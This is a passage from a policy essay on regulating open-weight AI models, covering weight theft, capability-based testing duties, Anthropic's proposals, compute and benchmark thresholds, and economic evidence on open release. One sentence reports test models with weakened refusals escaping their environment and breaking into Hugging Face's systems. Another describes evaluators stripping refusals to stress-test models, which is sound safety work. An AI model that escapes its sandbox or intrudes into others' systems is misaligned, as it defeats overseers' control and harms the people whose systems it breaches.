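Closed weights may spread too, through theft, and a thief could remove the safeguards just as someone who downloads open weights can. Thieves have good reason to want closed weights, and the data centres that hold them may be unable to withstand the most capable attackers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* identified no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, but warned that some of the necessary security improvements would take years.

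The risk of theft weakens the claim that closed models are safe, but it does little to support exempting open ones. A government that steals a model will probably keep it secret, whereas an open developer gives its model to everyone. Where theft is a serious risk, lawmakers have a reason to require better security from closed developers, but not to excuse open ones from testing.

Releases from abroad are a harder problem. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, shares the worries about recall and guardrails but thinks an American ban would be a big mistake, because most of the capable open models are Chinese and would keep spreading. Any national testing duty is limited for the same reason. If China exempts its developers, an American law can make Alder and Birch wait, but a Chinese company can take Birch's place in the table.

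Hedlin expects open models to need a safety regime of their own. He thinks the two governments could agree on one more easily if both countries had frontier open models, since each would then be accepting similar limits. He also wants Washington to promise American developers tens of billions of dollars, payable when they deliver open models that meet set standards of performance and safety. Public money would then cover the burden that exemption is supposed to relieve, without removing the tests.

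Chinese developers may be easier to reach than the objection assumes. Z.AI put its name to a framework that sets stricter limits for open models than for closed ones. According to the framework, the company cited the risk of misuse when it released GLM-5.3 in August 2026. Selected security partners tested the model first, then other users got access through an interface, and Z.AI published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. One company did this voluntarily, and a rival could have skipped every step. But it shows that a developer competing in open models can delay publication for safety and still release the weights.

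*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* calls the misuse of open-weight models a shared international concern, because people can download the models across borders. But even a treaty on open releases would miss some dangerous models, since a government could build and use one without publishing its weights. In *Our position on open-weights models*, Amodei (2026) says his main fear is that an authoritarian government will build the most powerful AI and use it for military superiority or repression.

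## The case for rules based on capability instead of openness

Suppose a law exempts any model whose licence lets everyone use, modify and share it freely. Kimi K3 would not qualify, because its licence requires large hosting companies to sign a separate agreement with Moonshot. If Moonshot deleted that clause, K3 would become exempt, even though its weights would be the same and a criminal could do the same things with them.

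Some people argue that regulatory duties should depend on a model's capability instead of its licence. *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026), by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, argues that a testing duty is easier to justify legally if it is tied to capability instead of openness, because regulators generally care about foreseeable risk, capability and the likelihood of harm. A rule based on openness can also leave out closed models. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing with weakened refusals had escaped their test environment, reached the internet and broken into Hugging Face's systems. Mishcon de Reya notes that OpenAI took about ten days to identify the problem.

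### Amodei's statement of July 27, 2026

The best-known proposal of this kind is Anthropic's July statement. Dario Amodei wrote it while American officials were considering banning American companies from using Chinese open models, and after critics had accused Anthropic of wanting such a ban. He replied that Anthropic had never asked for one. He considers harmless open models a public good because they cost nothing beyond the computing power to run them. He argued that a ban on business use would protect American AI companies from competition but do little against misuse, since "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses".

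Amodei proposes three measures instead. First, he wants the United States to stop selling powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and to crack down on smuggling. China makes few such chips, so he expects these controls to keep its developers behind and leave fewer powerful models outside the reach of American law. Second, he wants the government to act against large-scale distillation, which takes far less computation than training from scratch and lets developers partly evade the chip controls. Third, he wants every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, to be tested for cyber, biological and alignment risks before release. He would welcome an exemption for weaker models, such as those from start-ups and universities.

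Of the three measures, only the testing duty is based on capability. The other two concern who trains a model and how, and they would fall hardest on Chinese companies, which make most of the strongest open models. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* describes the package as regulation of the chokepoints that determine how powerful open models can become. Mike Masnick, in Techdirt (2026), objects that tests catch a dangerous capability however the model acquired it, so action against distillation adds nothing to safety and only hinders cheaper competitors.

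Masnick is right about misuse. But no release test would catch a model that a government trained in secret and gave only to its army, which is the case Amodei fears most. Mishcon de Reya replies that this concern is about which state holds the capability, and that acting on it may be sound American policy without being a safety measure. Someone can therefore accept the testing requirement but reject the measures against China.

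### The November plan

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 30, 2026) outlines legislation built on five principles. Companies would assess the risks whenever they began training a new frontier model or using one internally. Government agencies or licensed outside organisations would test frontier models, and the government could block those that posed an unacceptable risk. Evaluators would work inside the companies with roughly the same access as employees. Companies would have to wait before using a much stronger model to build the next one, and further legislation would moderate the pace of the whole industry.

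Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, summarises all five principles and reports neither an exemption nor an extra duty for open weights. That fits the July position, but lawmakers would still have some drafting to do. The power to block would cover "commercial model releases" and internal use, and a company that posts its weights for free could argue that its release is not commercial. Amodei also wants strong security for model weights, a duty that can last only until publication for an open developer.

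### Deciding which models to test

A regulator can't run months of tests on every model, so it needs a quick way to pick out the ones that might be dangerous. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (June 2026) would cover developers whose models take more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic steps of arithmetic) to train, and that either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

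A compute threshold, which the EU's AI Act also uses, is attractive because a developer can tell before training starts whether a model will cross it. A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six operations per parameter per token of text. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens therefore needs about 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just below the Act's threshold of 10²⁵, and another two trillion tokens would put it above.

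Compute measures what goes into a model, however, and the amount needed for a given ability can fall. Anthropic concedes this and suggests that a threshold based on capability may make sense later. Distillation already reduces the compute needed. Amodei complains that it produces much better models than a company's chips would ordinarily allow, and those models are the most likely to fall below a compute threshold.

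The financial condition creates a bigger gap for open models. According to figures the Open Source Initiative cited, open models account for a fifth of usage but only 4% of revenue. A company that gave away a dangerous model and spent $900 million a year on research could have no obligations under the June framework, which is hard to reconcile with testing "all sufficiently capable models".

A benchmark threshold is based on what a model can do. A regulator could, for example, require tests of any model that scores above a set level on the Epoch Capabilities Index. But general ability is an imperfect measure of danger. A model trained without virology papers might score very well yet be useless for making a biological weapon, while a specialised hacking model might be dangerous despite a poor score. A developer could also tune a model to score just below the threshold.

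The regulator must then decide whether the threshold for full tests should be a fixed score or a distance from the frontier. In a reply on X to the investor Gavin Baker, Amodei favours lighter tests for models behind the frontier, and supports testing open models as they get closer to it. This spares challengers, but it can let a dangerous model avoid full tests. Take Alder and Birch at their original scores of 100 and 80, both gaining 10 points a year. Suppose full tests apply to any model within 15 points of the leader, and that a model with 100 points can help someone build a weapon. Alder's model gets the full tests now. Two years later Birch publishes a model at 100 points, but it gets the lighter tests because Alder has reached 120. Society's defences may have improved by then, but the rule does not require anyone to check.

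Hazard tests avoid these proxies by directly measuring whether a model can do something dangerous, such as break into a well-defended network. Many developers already have something similar. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares the policies of twelve companies and describes capability thresholds as the points at which specific abilities would pose severe risk and require new safeguards. But companies seldom define those points well. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored every company below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, because many thresholds used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without defining them in measurable terms.

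The triggers work better together. Regulators can use compute or a fixed benchmark score to decide which models need hazard tests, then use the test results to decide which requirements apply. NTIA observed in 2024 that closed models were good indicators of what open ones would later be able to do, so testers can use the results for Alder's model to decide what to look for in Birch's.

### Who tests, and what happens when a model fails

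Anthropic's June framework lists four dangers: biological weapons, offensive cyber operations, loss of control of AI systems, and automated research that speeds up any of these. Developers would test their own models, and at least one independent evaluator would also examine them and publish a review. Because a company might look for the most lenient evaluator, a government agency could rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random.

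Because anyone can retrain published weights, evaluators have to test an open model as an attacker might modify it, not only as its developer released it. Before measuring what the model can do, they train away its refusals, fine-tune it on material from the relevant dangerous field and connect it to suitable tools.

The result depends on how much the testers may spend. A weakly protected model can pass if they spend nothing, while even a harmless model will fail if they spend enough to train a new one, because they will have added the dangerous capability themselves. A sensible budget is what a plausible criminal group could afford, and the testers should compare the result with what the same money would achieve using models that are already public. No test can anticipate every modification, so a company that later turns the model into a specialised hacking tool should have to test its own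 version.

If a model fails, the remedies in the June framework include fines, a bar on releasing further models until the developer corrects the violation and, in extreme cases, limits on access to models already in use. These remedies suit closed services better than open weights, for which the decision made before publication matters most. A developer cannot limit access to copies that others have downloaded. It may also be unable to correct the violation, in which case a literal reading of the framework would bar it from releasing another covered model indefinitely.

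A draft bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress would make that decision harder to reach. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) gives the test for blocking a model: a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The word "imminent" suits open weights poorly, because a court could allow a release when the likely harm was a year away, and nobody could recall the copies once the harm was close. The Commerce Department would also have to persuade a federal court that owed no deference to the department or the evaluators, according to Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*. After critics attacked the draft, Anthropic's head of federal affairs promised to revise part of it and suggested that later proposals would address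 some of the other complaints.

### The same duty or the same permitted risk

People may call a capability rule "neutral" between open and closed models because it gives every developer the same duty, such as running a particular test before release, or because it allows every release the same amount of risk. The second kind of neutrality may demand more of open models.

Suppose, using invented figures, that a model with no safeguards would enable 100 serious attacks a year, and the law permits 10. A closed service blocks 95 of them, which leaves 5. If the developer publishes the weights instead, attackers strip out most of the safeguards and 80 attacks remain. Both releases might pass a rule that only required testing the model as shipped, but only the closed release would meet the 10-attack limit. If safeguards kept blocking 95% of attacks on a closed service and 20% on an open model, an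 open developer could publish only a model that would enable at most 12.5 attacks a year without safeguards, while a closed developer could go as high as 200.

The closed model can also fail the standard. If there were a one-in-ten chance each year that a thief would steal the weights and post them online, the expected number of attacks would rise from 5 to 12.5, and the model would fail until its developer improved security.

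Anthropic's framework leans towards a neutral standard, because it would penalise models that pose a significant risk "as deployed", taking active safeguards into account. It would also require the agency to hold all covered models of equivalent capabilities "to the same standards". These provisions are consistent if "the same standards" means the same permitted risk, but they conflict if it means the same verdict for equally capable models, since one model may have much stronger safeguards than another.

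Anthropic has reason to want models with the same capabilities treated alike. When the government restricted Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June, the company protested that other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, had the same capability, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic won’t defend open weights*. If they did, a rule based on capability would have required officials to examine those models too.

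A neutral standard is the better choice where regulators can apply it. It would excuse open developers from monitoring strangers' computers, which they can't do, but would still require them to limit the danger in other ways. But nobody can yet estimate future attacks as precisely as in the example, so regulators will have to use specific duties instead and adjust them for how a developer releases its model.

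### Whether the rule would ban the best open models

Critics can use the same reasoning against the proposal. No developer can guarantee that safeguards will survive release, so the standard judges an open model largely by its raw abilities. As models improve, those abilities will include dangerous ones. In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, the blogger Scott Alexander reports that the industry expects open models to have dangerous hacking skills within a year. He suggests that Amodei's praise for models without such skills implies opposition to open models that have them. The standard could therefore keep every leading open model off the market, even if the law ruled out a ban on open weights.

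Amodei replies that testing should determine whether open models pose a greater risk and whether developers can reduce it, and mentions research into training methods that might make them safer. The programmer antirez, who thinks leaks from closed laboratories are the greater danger, agrees that developers could leave certain branches of science out of the training data and still produce useful models. Leaving out data is a plausible answer for biology but a less convincing one for hacking, because a good programmer needs many of the same skills as someone looking for flaws to exploit.

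The objection that a strict standard amounts to a ban is partly right, because the standard could hold back the most capable open models for as long as defences lagged behind. Whether that is a fault in the standard depends on how much harm those models would do.

Alexander himself would wait. He expects AI to make attacks somewhat more effective before it makes them vastly more effective, so that a smaller disaster will prompt governments to act in time. He admits that bioterrorism is so rare, and AI progress so fast, that the smaller disaster may never come. Waiting also carries an added risk with open weights, since the model that caused the first disaster would remain available after governments acted.

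### Who gains from mandatory testing

David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, said of Anthropic that "they won’t stop until they kneecap open source". He was accusing the company of regulatory capture, which means shaping regulation to suit itself at its rivals' expense. Masnick argues that legally required safety testing can turn into expensive box-ticking that only the largest companies can afford, causing smaller developers to drop out. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) raises a related doubt about letting the industry police itself when Anthropic is winning the commercial race.

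Amodei answers that his proposals burden the leading companies and spare their challengers. California's SB 53, which Anthropic supported, exempts companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue, and he wants limits on the pace of development to apply only to the best models. Mishcon de Reya calls an exemption for smaller developers the right structure, but says AI laboratories shouldn't set the thresholds alone. The exemption protects volunteers and start-ups well, but does less for a company just above the threshold, which might pay as much for a test as a rival with fifty times its revenue. Sparing challengers also has a safety drawback, because an exempt company can overtake a leader that has to wait, as Birch did.

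The leaked draft bill complicates the charge of regulatory capture. Anthropic probably would not have proposed a bill that made models so difficult to block if it wanted heavy regulation to crush its rivals. Hashim also sees business interests in the draft, but thinks they made it weaker, because the company wanted protection from a government that had already acted against it. Lawmakers have good reason to distrust the details Anthropic chose, but they can do so without rejecting a rule based on capability.

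In September, Constantin (2026) reported in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* that Sacks prefers product liability to a system of approvals. Liability would spare developers the cost of testing in advance, and courts would deal with those who caused harm. But Mishcon de Reya finds no precedent on whether it is negligent to release an open model that later enables a large attack. A developer may also be unable to pay for the damage or too far away to be sued.

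### Developers outside the law's reach

A foreign developer can ignore an American test and post its weights anyway. Masnick adds that vetting technology in advance often helps foreign competitors, who keep building while domestic companies wait. Amodei concedes much of this, writing that testing would have to be global to be effective and that even the Chinese Communist Party would need to take part. He thinks limited cooperation against biological weapons may be possible because China would also suffer from them.

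Until then, a national rule would still cover the American closed models that usually reach a dangerous capability first. It could also stop American companies from hosting untested foreign models, but not criminals from downloading them. Chip controls might delay Chinese models, but Amodei would then be asking Beijing to cooperate on testing while Washington tries to slow China's developers. antirez, who expects Chinese progress to continue regardless of export policy, wants a joint safety organisation with experts from around the world. In the November essay, Amodei applauds the White House for steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. The hotline would let the two governments warn each other but would not commit either to testing a model before release.

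## Evidence on whether open release speeds research and the frontier

Publishing weights can speed up the frontier only if it helps the leading developers build better models sooner or helps a follower overtake them. The leaders in 2026 are closed companies with stronger models than any they could download, so they gain mainly from what others learn and publish. Researchers can run experiments on open weights that a closed service would not permit, and the leaders can read the results. Developers that publish weights often publish their training methods too, and the leaders can copy those directly.

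Derivative models mostly help the field behind the frontier, because the base models they start from are usually behind it. Price competition could speed up frontier progress by pushing closed laboratories to work faster, or slow it by cutting the revenue that pays for their research.

### Research activity after LLaMA

Meta announced its first LLaMA model on February 24, 2023, and language-model researchers became much busier in the following weeks. Habibi (2025), in *Open Sourcing GPTs*, tried to measure how much of the increase was due to the release. Habibi started with more than 108,000 papers from 2019 onwards whose authors had posted their code on GitHub, a site where programmers store and edit code together. Habibi then used a classifier to pick out the papers on language models and treated everyone who had worked on those papers' code as a language-model researcher. The study measured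 activity by each person's weekly contributions on GitHub, mainly changes to code, because patents and publications come out too late to show what happened in a particular month.

To account for any general rise in programmers' activity, Habibi compared language-model researchers with people who had contributed to 20 popular projects with no direct connection to AI. Other AI researchers were unsuitable for comparison because LLaMA probably affected them too. The final sample had about 6,400 language-model researchers, none employed by Meta, and about 4,800 people in the comparison group. The estimated effect is the change in the researchers' activity minus the change in the comparison group's.

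By this measure, LLaMA's release raised researchers' contributions by 40% to 140%, depending on the method and the length of time studied. Contributions rose among both academic and industry researchers, though the rise in changes to public code was clear only among academics.

The percentages make the increase in work sound larger than it was. Habibi compared each person's activity with that person's own earlier average, then averaged the results so that a few very active people would not dominate. If one researcher goes from 1 contribution a week to 4, and another from 20 to 22, their average increase is 155%, but their combined output rises by only 24%. In raw numbers, Habibi estimated an increase of about 0.8 contributions per researcher per week.

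Habibi is cautious about attributing the increase to LLaMA, because language-model research was booming anyway and there were no data on who used the model. The researchers' activity was already rising somewhat faster than the comparison group's before the release, although adjusting for this changed the result little. OpenAI released GPT-4 in mid-March, so Habibi also analyzed only the days before that and found a smaller but still significant increase. The main weakness is the comparison group, which consists of people who maintain unrelated software. ChatGPT was less than three months old when Meta announced LLaMA, and this group's activity doesn't show how busy language-model researchers would have been without LLaMA.

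It is also unclear whether the paper, the code, the leaked weights or all of them contributed to the later rise in researchers' activity. Meta published code and training details on the first day, but *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2025) dates the leak of the weights to March 3. Habibi attributes the sharp fall in activity in the first week to people trying out the new model, but most people could not download it until that week was over.

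Habibi argues that such a rise would matter more than the arrival of one better model, because more research could keep the technology improving faster, while switching from an older open model to LLaMA would improve it only once. That is a plausible reason to expect a lasting effect. But code changes are weak evidence of discoveries, and Habibi did not trace any of this work into a later frontier model.

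### What researchers need the weights for

*The Use of Open Models in Research* (Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles, 2025), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), gives a better idea of the research itself. The researchers searched for papers that named one of eight families of open models, from GPT-2 to Llama 3, in the title or abstract. They reviewed up to 100 of the most cited papers for each family, about 550 in all, and found 258 whose authors had needed the weights, many of whom used them in more than one way.

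| Use of the weights | Share of the 258 papers |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning the model for a task or subject | 67% |
| Examining its internal workings | 27% |
| Compressing it to run on less hardware | 27% |
| Modifying it in other ways, such as extending how much text it can handle | 16% |
| Continuing its general training on large datasets | 8% |
| Combining it with other models | 8% |
| Testing it on different hardware | 1% |

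Miller and colleagues also examined 137 papers that used closed models. In almost all of them, the researchers only prompted the model and studied its answers. In a few, they fine-tuned a model through OpenAI's interface, which gave them little control and no view of what was changing inside the model. OpenAI could also change the terms without notice. During the study, it cut the limit on data a user could upload for fine-tuning from one gigabyte to 512 megabytes.

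Some research using open models was widely adopted. In 2022, university researchers used GPT-2 to demonstrate a new algorithm for attention, the step in which a model relates each part of a text to the others. The algorithm cut the memory and computation needed for long texts, and at least seven other papers in the CSET sample used it. Closed developers could also use it, since their models rely on attention, so this is a good candidate for open research that helped advance the frontier. But GPT-2 was small enough for a university group to train from scratch, so the inventors may have needed its published design more than its weights.

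The CSET study can't show whether open weights made research faster. Miller and colleagues selected papers whose authors had needed weights, and nobody knows what those researchers would have done without them. Some might have trained small models, joined a company or asked different questions. The sample also leaves out unpublished company research and any model released after April 2024.

Most of the models had between 7 and 70 billion parameters, and 49 of the papers relied on GPT-2, which dates from 2019. Much of this research could still have been done under a rule that held back only the most capable open models. The rule would do more harm to research on how the strongest models fail, because a finding about GPT-2 may not hold for a model more than a thousand times its size.

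A larger and more recent count, *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (Dunivin, 2026), searched 21 million papers and found about 157,000, published between January 2023 and June 2026, that used a language model as a research tool or studied one. Among the 2026 papers that used a single family of models, 44% used an open-weight one. Among those that used several families, 87% used at least one open-weight family.

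These figures don't measure how much research depends on openness, because Dunivin counted any use, including prompting that a closed model could have handled equally well. Among papers that used a single model family, Chinese models, mainly Alibaba's Qwen, accounted for about 60% of the open-weight choices, while the shares of Llama and Mistral fell from 2025 to 2026. After adjusting for date and field, Dunivin estimated that 37% of papers from Chinese institutions used a Chinese open model, against 9% of papers with no visible link to China. The corresponding estimates for other open models were 15% and 18.5%. If Chinese researchers had been choosing openness for its own sake, we would expect them to have favoured other open models too. Dunivin concludes that price, performance, language and access together determine what researchers use.

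### Cleaner evidence from genes and mice

Nobody has yet separated the effect of open weights from everything else happening in AI. Economists have come closer to isolating the effect of openness in genetics, where some research materials were open and similar ones were not. In *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation* (2013), Heidi Williams compared genes that the private company Celera sequenced first with genes that the public Human Genome Project sequenced first. Celera sold access to its data and restricted how buyers could use it, but only until the public project sequenced the same genes, which took two years at most. Even so, Williams found 20% to 30% less later research and product development on Celera's genes, and the gap remained after the restrictions ended.

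Bhaven Sampat and Williams, in *How Do Patents Affect Follow-On Innovation?* (2019), compared genes in successful and unsuccessful patent applications and found that, unlike Celera's restrictions, the patents made no important difference to later work on average. One possible reason is that a patent applicant has to publish the sequence, whereas Celera restricted access to the data itself. If so, researchers' access to the material matters most.

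Evidence from research mice supports the same conclusion as the evidence from Celera's genes. The chemical company DuPont controlled techniques for making certain genetically engineered mice, and in 1998 and 1999 it agreed with the US National Institutes of Health to ease the terms for academics. Fiona Murray and colleagues, in *Of Mice and Academics* (2016), found that research building on these mice then increased compared with research on other engineered mice. Much of the increase came from researchers exploring a wider range of questions. This fits the CSET finding that people with access to a model's weights can do more kinds of work than people who can use it only through an interface.

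Like closed AI models, Celera's data was available to paying customers, who could not freely build on it or share it. In other ways the comparison is weak. Any laboratory could work with a published gene sequence, but few can run a model with trillions of parameters. AI models also go out of date quickly, while a gene stays the same. Celera's restrictions could last two years, but Epoch AI has found that recent open-weight models have matched the closed frontier after about four months on average, so researchers shut out of a closed model wait less time for an equally good open one.

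More importantly, all three studies measured work that built on something that already existed. Williams showed that people did less with the genes Celera had sequenced, but not whether Celera would have sequenced them without expecting to sell the data. Similarly, AI researchers might learn a great deal from the weights of a leading closed model, but a company that had to give them away might not spend hundreds of millions of dollars on the next one.

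### How DeepSeek's methods spread

DeepSeek publishes detailed papers as well as weights, and the spread of two of its techniques shows that the papers can have an effect independent of the weights.

A language model stores intermediate results for every token it has read, which takes a lot of memory when a document is long. DeepSeek's 2024 paper on its V2 model introduced multi-head latent attention, which compresses these results. Moonshot used the technique the following year in Kimi K2, whose design is closely based on DeepSeek-V3, but trained K2 from scratch on about 15.5 trillion tokens. Moonshot therefore needed DeepSeek's design but not its weights. Publishing the weights still had some use, since anyone could run the model and check that the design worked on a large scale.

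The other technique concerns reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and training strengthens whatever scored well. Developers commonly trained a second model to estimate how good a score to expect. In *DeepSeekMath* (2024), researchers at DeepSeek and their colleagues did without the second model by having the first one answer the same question several times. Their method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), gives each answer a value:

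value = (score − group's average score) ÷ group's standard deviation

Suppose the model answers a question four times and gets it right once, scoring 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The average score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so the right answer gets a value of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training then makes the right answer more likely and the wrong ones less likely.

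Alibaba's Qwen team used GRPO to train its own mathematical models in September 2024, four months before DeepSeek released R1. Again, the team needed only the paper describing the method. Weights mattered more when researchers wanted to improve the method. In *DAPO* (2025), researchers from ByteDance and Tsinghua University changed several parts of GRPO and tested their version on an open Qwen model with 32 billion parameters. Their model scored slightly higher on a hard school mathematics contest than the one DeepSeek had trained from the same base model, and it took half as many training steps. Because both groups started from the same weights, their results were much better evidence about the training methods than results from two unrelated models would have been.

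Open weights also save money for anyone doing this kind of research. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026) cites computing costs of about $294,000 for R1's reinforcement learning and $5.6 million for its base model. On those figures, a group that started from a published base model would avoid about 95% of the combined cost. The figures come mostly from DeepSeek, leave out earlier experiments, and are doubted by some, but the difference in cost between the two stages is very large.

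The developers that openly adopted these techniques were all behind the frontier at the time. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish too little about their training for outsiders to know whether they use either one. They have strong reason to read DeepSeek's papers and much less reason to want its weights, so if open developers do speed up the frontier, they most likely do so through published methods. A safety test required only before the release of weights would not stop anyone publishing a paper, but it might reduce publication indirectly if it led developers to keep their weights private. People can work out much of a model's design from its published files, so a developer has less reason to keep the design secret once it releases the weights.

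### Derivative models and price competition

Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025) report in *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* that Hugging Face had counted more than 150,000 published derivatives of Qwen models alone by August 2026. A few derivatives of open models have reached the frontier in a narrow field. Miller and colleagues report that researchers at Ohio State University fine-tuned several open models on chemistry, and that one of them beat GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus on many chemistry tasks. Habibi mentions a derivative of LLaMA that, by its developers' account, wrote code about as well as GPT-4. Such models can be very useful to chemists and programmers, but they advance the general frontier only if a leading developer borrows the data or training method behind them.

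Open models affect closed laboratories more directly through price competition. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, by Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis, finds that open models cost about 90% less than comparable closed ones on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models. MIT Sloan reported that open models handled 20% of the tokens on OpenRouter, and the investor Tomasz Tunguz describes a later snapshot in which they handled 69%. Tunguz also notes that OpenRouter is only part of the AI economy.

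How much competition from open models hurts closed laboratories depends on which customers leave. *How should AI be priced?*, a Toulouse School of Economics paper, describes a pricing model in which customers who get little value from AI move to a cheap open model and those who get the most stay with the premium one. The closed company does best by cutting prices for customers in between. It can still earn a lot from its most demanding customers, who are also the most likely to pay for a better model.

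Lower prices also increase use. In an earlier version of the OpenRouter study, Demirer and colleagues estimated that in the short run a 10% price cut raises use by slightly more than 10%. Price cuts therefore leave the industry's total revenue about the same, although an individual company can still lose customers to a rival.

Taboga compares what happened after two Chinese releases. After DeepSeek R1 appeared in January 2025, use of open models rose sharply while use of closed models kept growing, and American laboratories responded partly by releasing open models of their own. After Kimi K3 appeared in July 2026, American laboratories responded with a quick series of new products. This is what one would expect if competition pushes the leaders to move faster, but Taboga does not present it as evidence of cause, and companies may have planned those products months earlier. A company can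 also launch a product sooner without having trained a better model.

Investors appeared to expect K3 to hurt other developers of open models more than closed laboratories. Over the two trading days around its release, shares in two Chinese developers of open models, Z.AI (also known as Zhipu AI) and MiniMax, fell 35% and 17%. Futures tied to the value of OpenAI and Anthropic fell 5% and 2%. Other news was moving markets at the time, and few people may trade those futures, so the exact figures deserve little weight. But the difference makes sense, because K3 cost only about 29% less than OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to run through the same set of tests and ran at about half the speed. Companies that sell little except access to an open model also had more to fear from K3 than companies with established products and customers. If open releases reduce any developer's research budget, they may affect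 other open developers first.

The nearest thing to newer causal evidence also comes from financial markets. Björkegren examined 47 model releases from late 2022 to 2025 and found that yields on long-term US government bonds typically fell by about 0.1 percentage points around closed releases and rose by about as much around open ones. Investors may expect the two kinds of release to affect the economy differently. But the result depends on release dates being unrelated to other market news. Björkegren also lists several possible explanations, including beliefs about who will profit from AI and how widely it will spread, so the yield changes don't show whether investors expect the frontier to advance faster.

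### Why the best models stay closed

Closed models have led throughout the period in which open release is supposed to have sped up AI development. Habibi dates their lead on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, to GPT-3 in 2020, and they were still ahead in Epoch AI's comparisons in October 2026. This counts against the idea that an open community will naturally outpace a few secretive companies. It is weaker evidence against the claim that openness speeds up the frontier. Closed laboratories can use everything that open ones publish while giving little back, so they would stay ahead even if open research were speeding everyone up.

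Developers' own choices also help keep the best models closed. Habibi studied 86 models and compared each one's MMLU score with that of the best open model available at the time. For every extra 10 points of lead on the 100-point scale, the developer was 10 to 11 percentage points less likely to release the model openly. This agrees with the model by Qiu and colleagues, and it means that the models researchers and rivals could learn most from are the least likely to be released openly.

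Habibi also built an economic model of the decision. A firm owns a better AI model than the best open one, along with some share of all the products that could use it. If the firm opens its model, quality in the next period is

*q*′ = *q* + ψ*K*(own) + φ*K*(others)

Here *q* is the model's current quality, and each *K* is the computing power that the firm or outsiders devote to using the model in their products. ψ and φ set how much that computing power improves the model. If the firm keeps its model closed, it loses the last term but can charge outsiders for access.

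A firm with few products gains little from a better model, so it prefers the fees. A firm that owns most of the products makes nearly all the improvements itself and hardly needs outsiders. Firms in between gain most from open release, so willingness to release a model openly rises with firm size and then falls. Habibi argues that even the largest technology companies own only a modest share of the possible uses of language models. If so, larger firms should be more willing to release openly. This fits the finding from the 86 models that Google, Meta and Microsoft were about 21 percentage points more likely than other for-profit developers to release a model openly, after adjusting for the model's quality.

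Habibi's theory depends on φ, the amount by which outsiders' work improves the shared model. Habibi assumes that outsiders do improve it, as they do in open-source software, but outsiders who fine-tune a large open-weight model leave the shared version unchanged. If φ is small enough, the firm in the theory never publishes its model. The theory therefore explains why a firm would open its model if doing so sped up development, but it provides no evidence that opening a model has that effect.

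In other economic models, more openness can reduce investment. Xu and colleagues describe an established developer whose customer adapts its model for a product. The customer gradually learns how to work with that model, so switching to a rival becomes less attractive. If this learning is valuable enough, the developer charges a low fee at first to encourage the customer to invest, and earns its money later. If the law requires full openness, the published information makes a rival's model easier to adapt, so the developer no longer expects to keep the customer and raises its initial fee. The customer may then put less work into adapting the model. Xu and colleagues call this an "openness trap" when the early loss is greater than the later gain from easier switching. The trap can disappear if the customer's experience is just as useful with the rival's model.

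Partial openness can cause a milder version of the problem. Qiu and colleagues summarise a study in which it leads the first companies that fine-tune a model to put in less effort, leaving developers, fine-tuners and consumers worse off than with no openness. Both results are about companies that adapt existing models, so they concern development behind the frontier. Xu and colleagues also assume that the law requires openness, whereas an exemption only rewards developers that choose it.

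In Habibi's model, developing a new AI model generally becomes less worthwhile as the best free one improves, because the new model costs more to build and has to compete with something customers can already use for nothing. Small firms give up first, and eventually only large ones still find it profitable to try. Good open models could therefore reduce the number of companies competing at the frontier, even while giving each of them more research to draw on.

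## Evidence on how fast capabilities spread and what open weights add

On general tests, the best open-weight models of 2025 and 2026 have usually matched what the best closed models could do three to six months earlier. They have been further behind in hacking, and further still on tests whose questions are private. A short lag doesn't show that openness determined how fast capabilities spread, because developers of open models also learn from closed models, hire from the same pool of engineers and make discoveries of their own.

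### How to measure a lag

The simplest way to measure how far open models lag behind closed ones is to take an open model's score and find the first day a publicly available closed model scored as high. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) did this with an index from the evaluator Artificial Analysis. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on November 4, 2026, 64 days after Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same level. By December 3 no better open model had appeared, so the lag had grown to 93 days.

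Open-weight models' lag grows each day until the next strong open release, so it is at its lowest when measured on release day. Measured that way, Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 130 days in early 2025, Kimi K3 95 days and Amazon's Ergo 175 days.

Averages over a longer period avoid this problem. In October 2025, Epoch AI compared the best open and closed models at each level of its Capabilities Index (ECI) that both had reached since January 2023, and found that open models lagged by about three months on average. The lag varied widely. DeepSeek-V2 took 14 months to match GPT-4, but for seven weeks in 2024 Llama 3.1 405B was level with the best closed model.

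Epoch AI's next estimate, from May 2026, puts the lag at four months, the figure many people quote. For each day from January 1 to May 28, Epoch estimated how long ago the closed frontier had been at about the level of the best open model available. The rise from three months to four is weak evidence that open models fell further behind, because the earlier figure had a 90% confidence interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months and the method had changed in between.

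### Four months or seven

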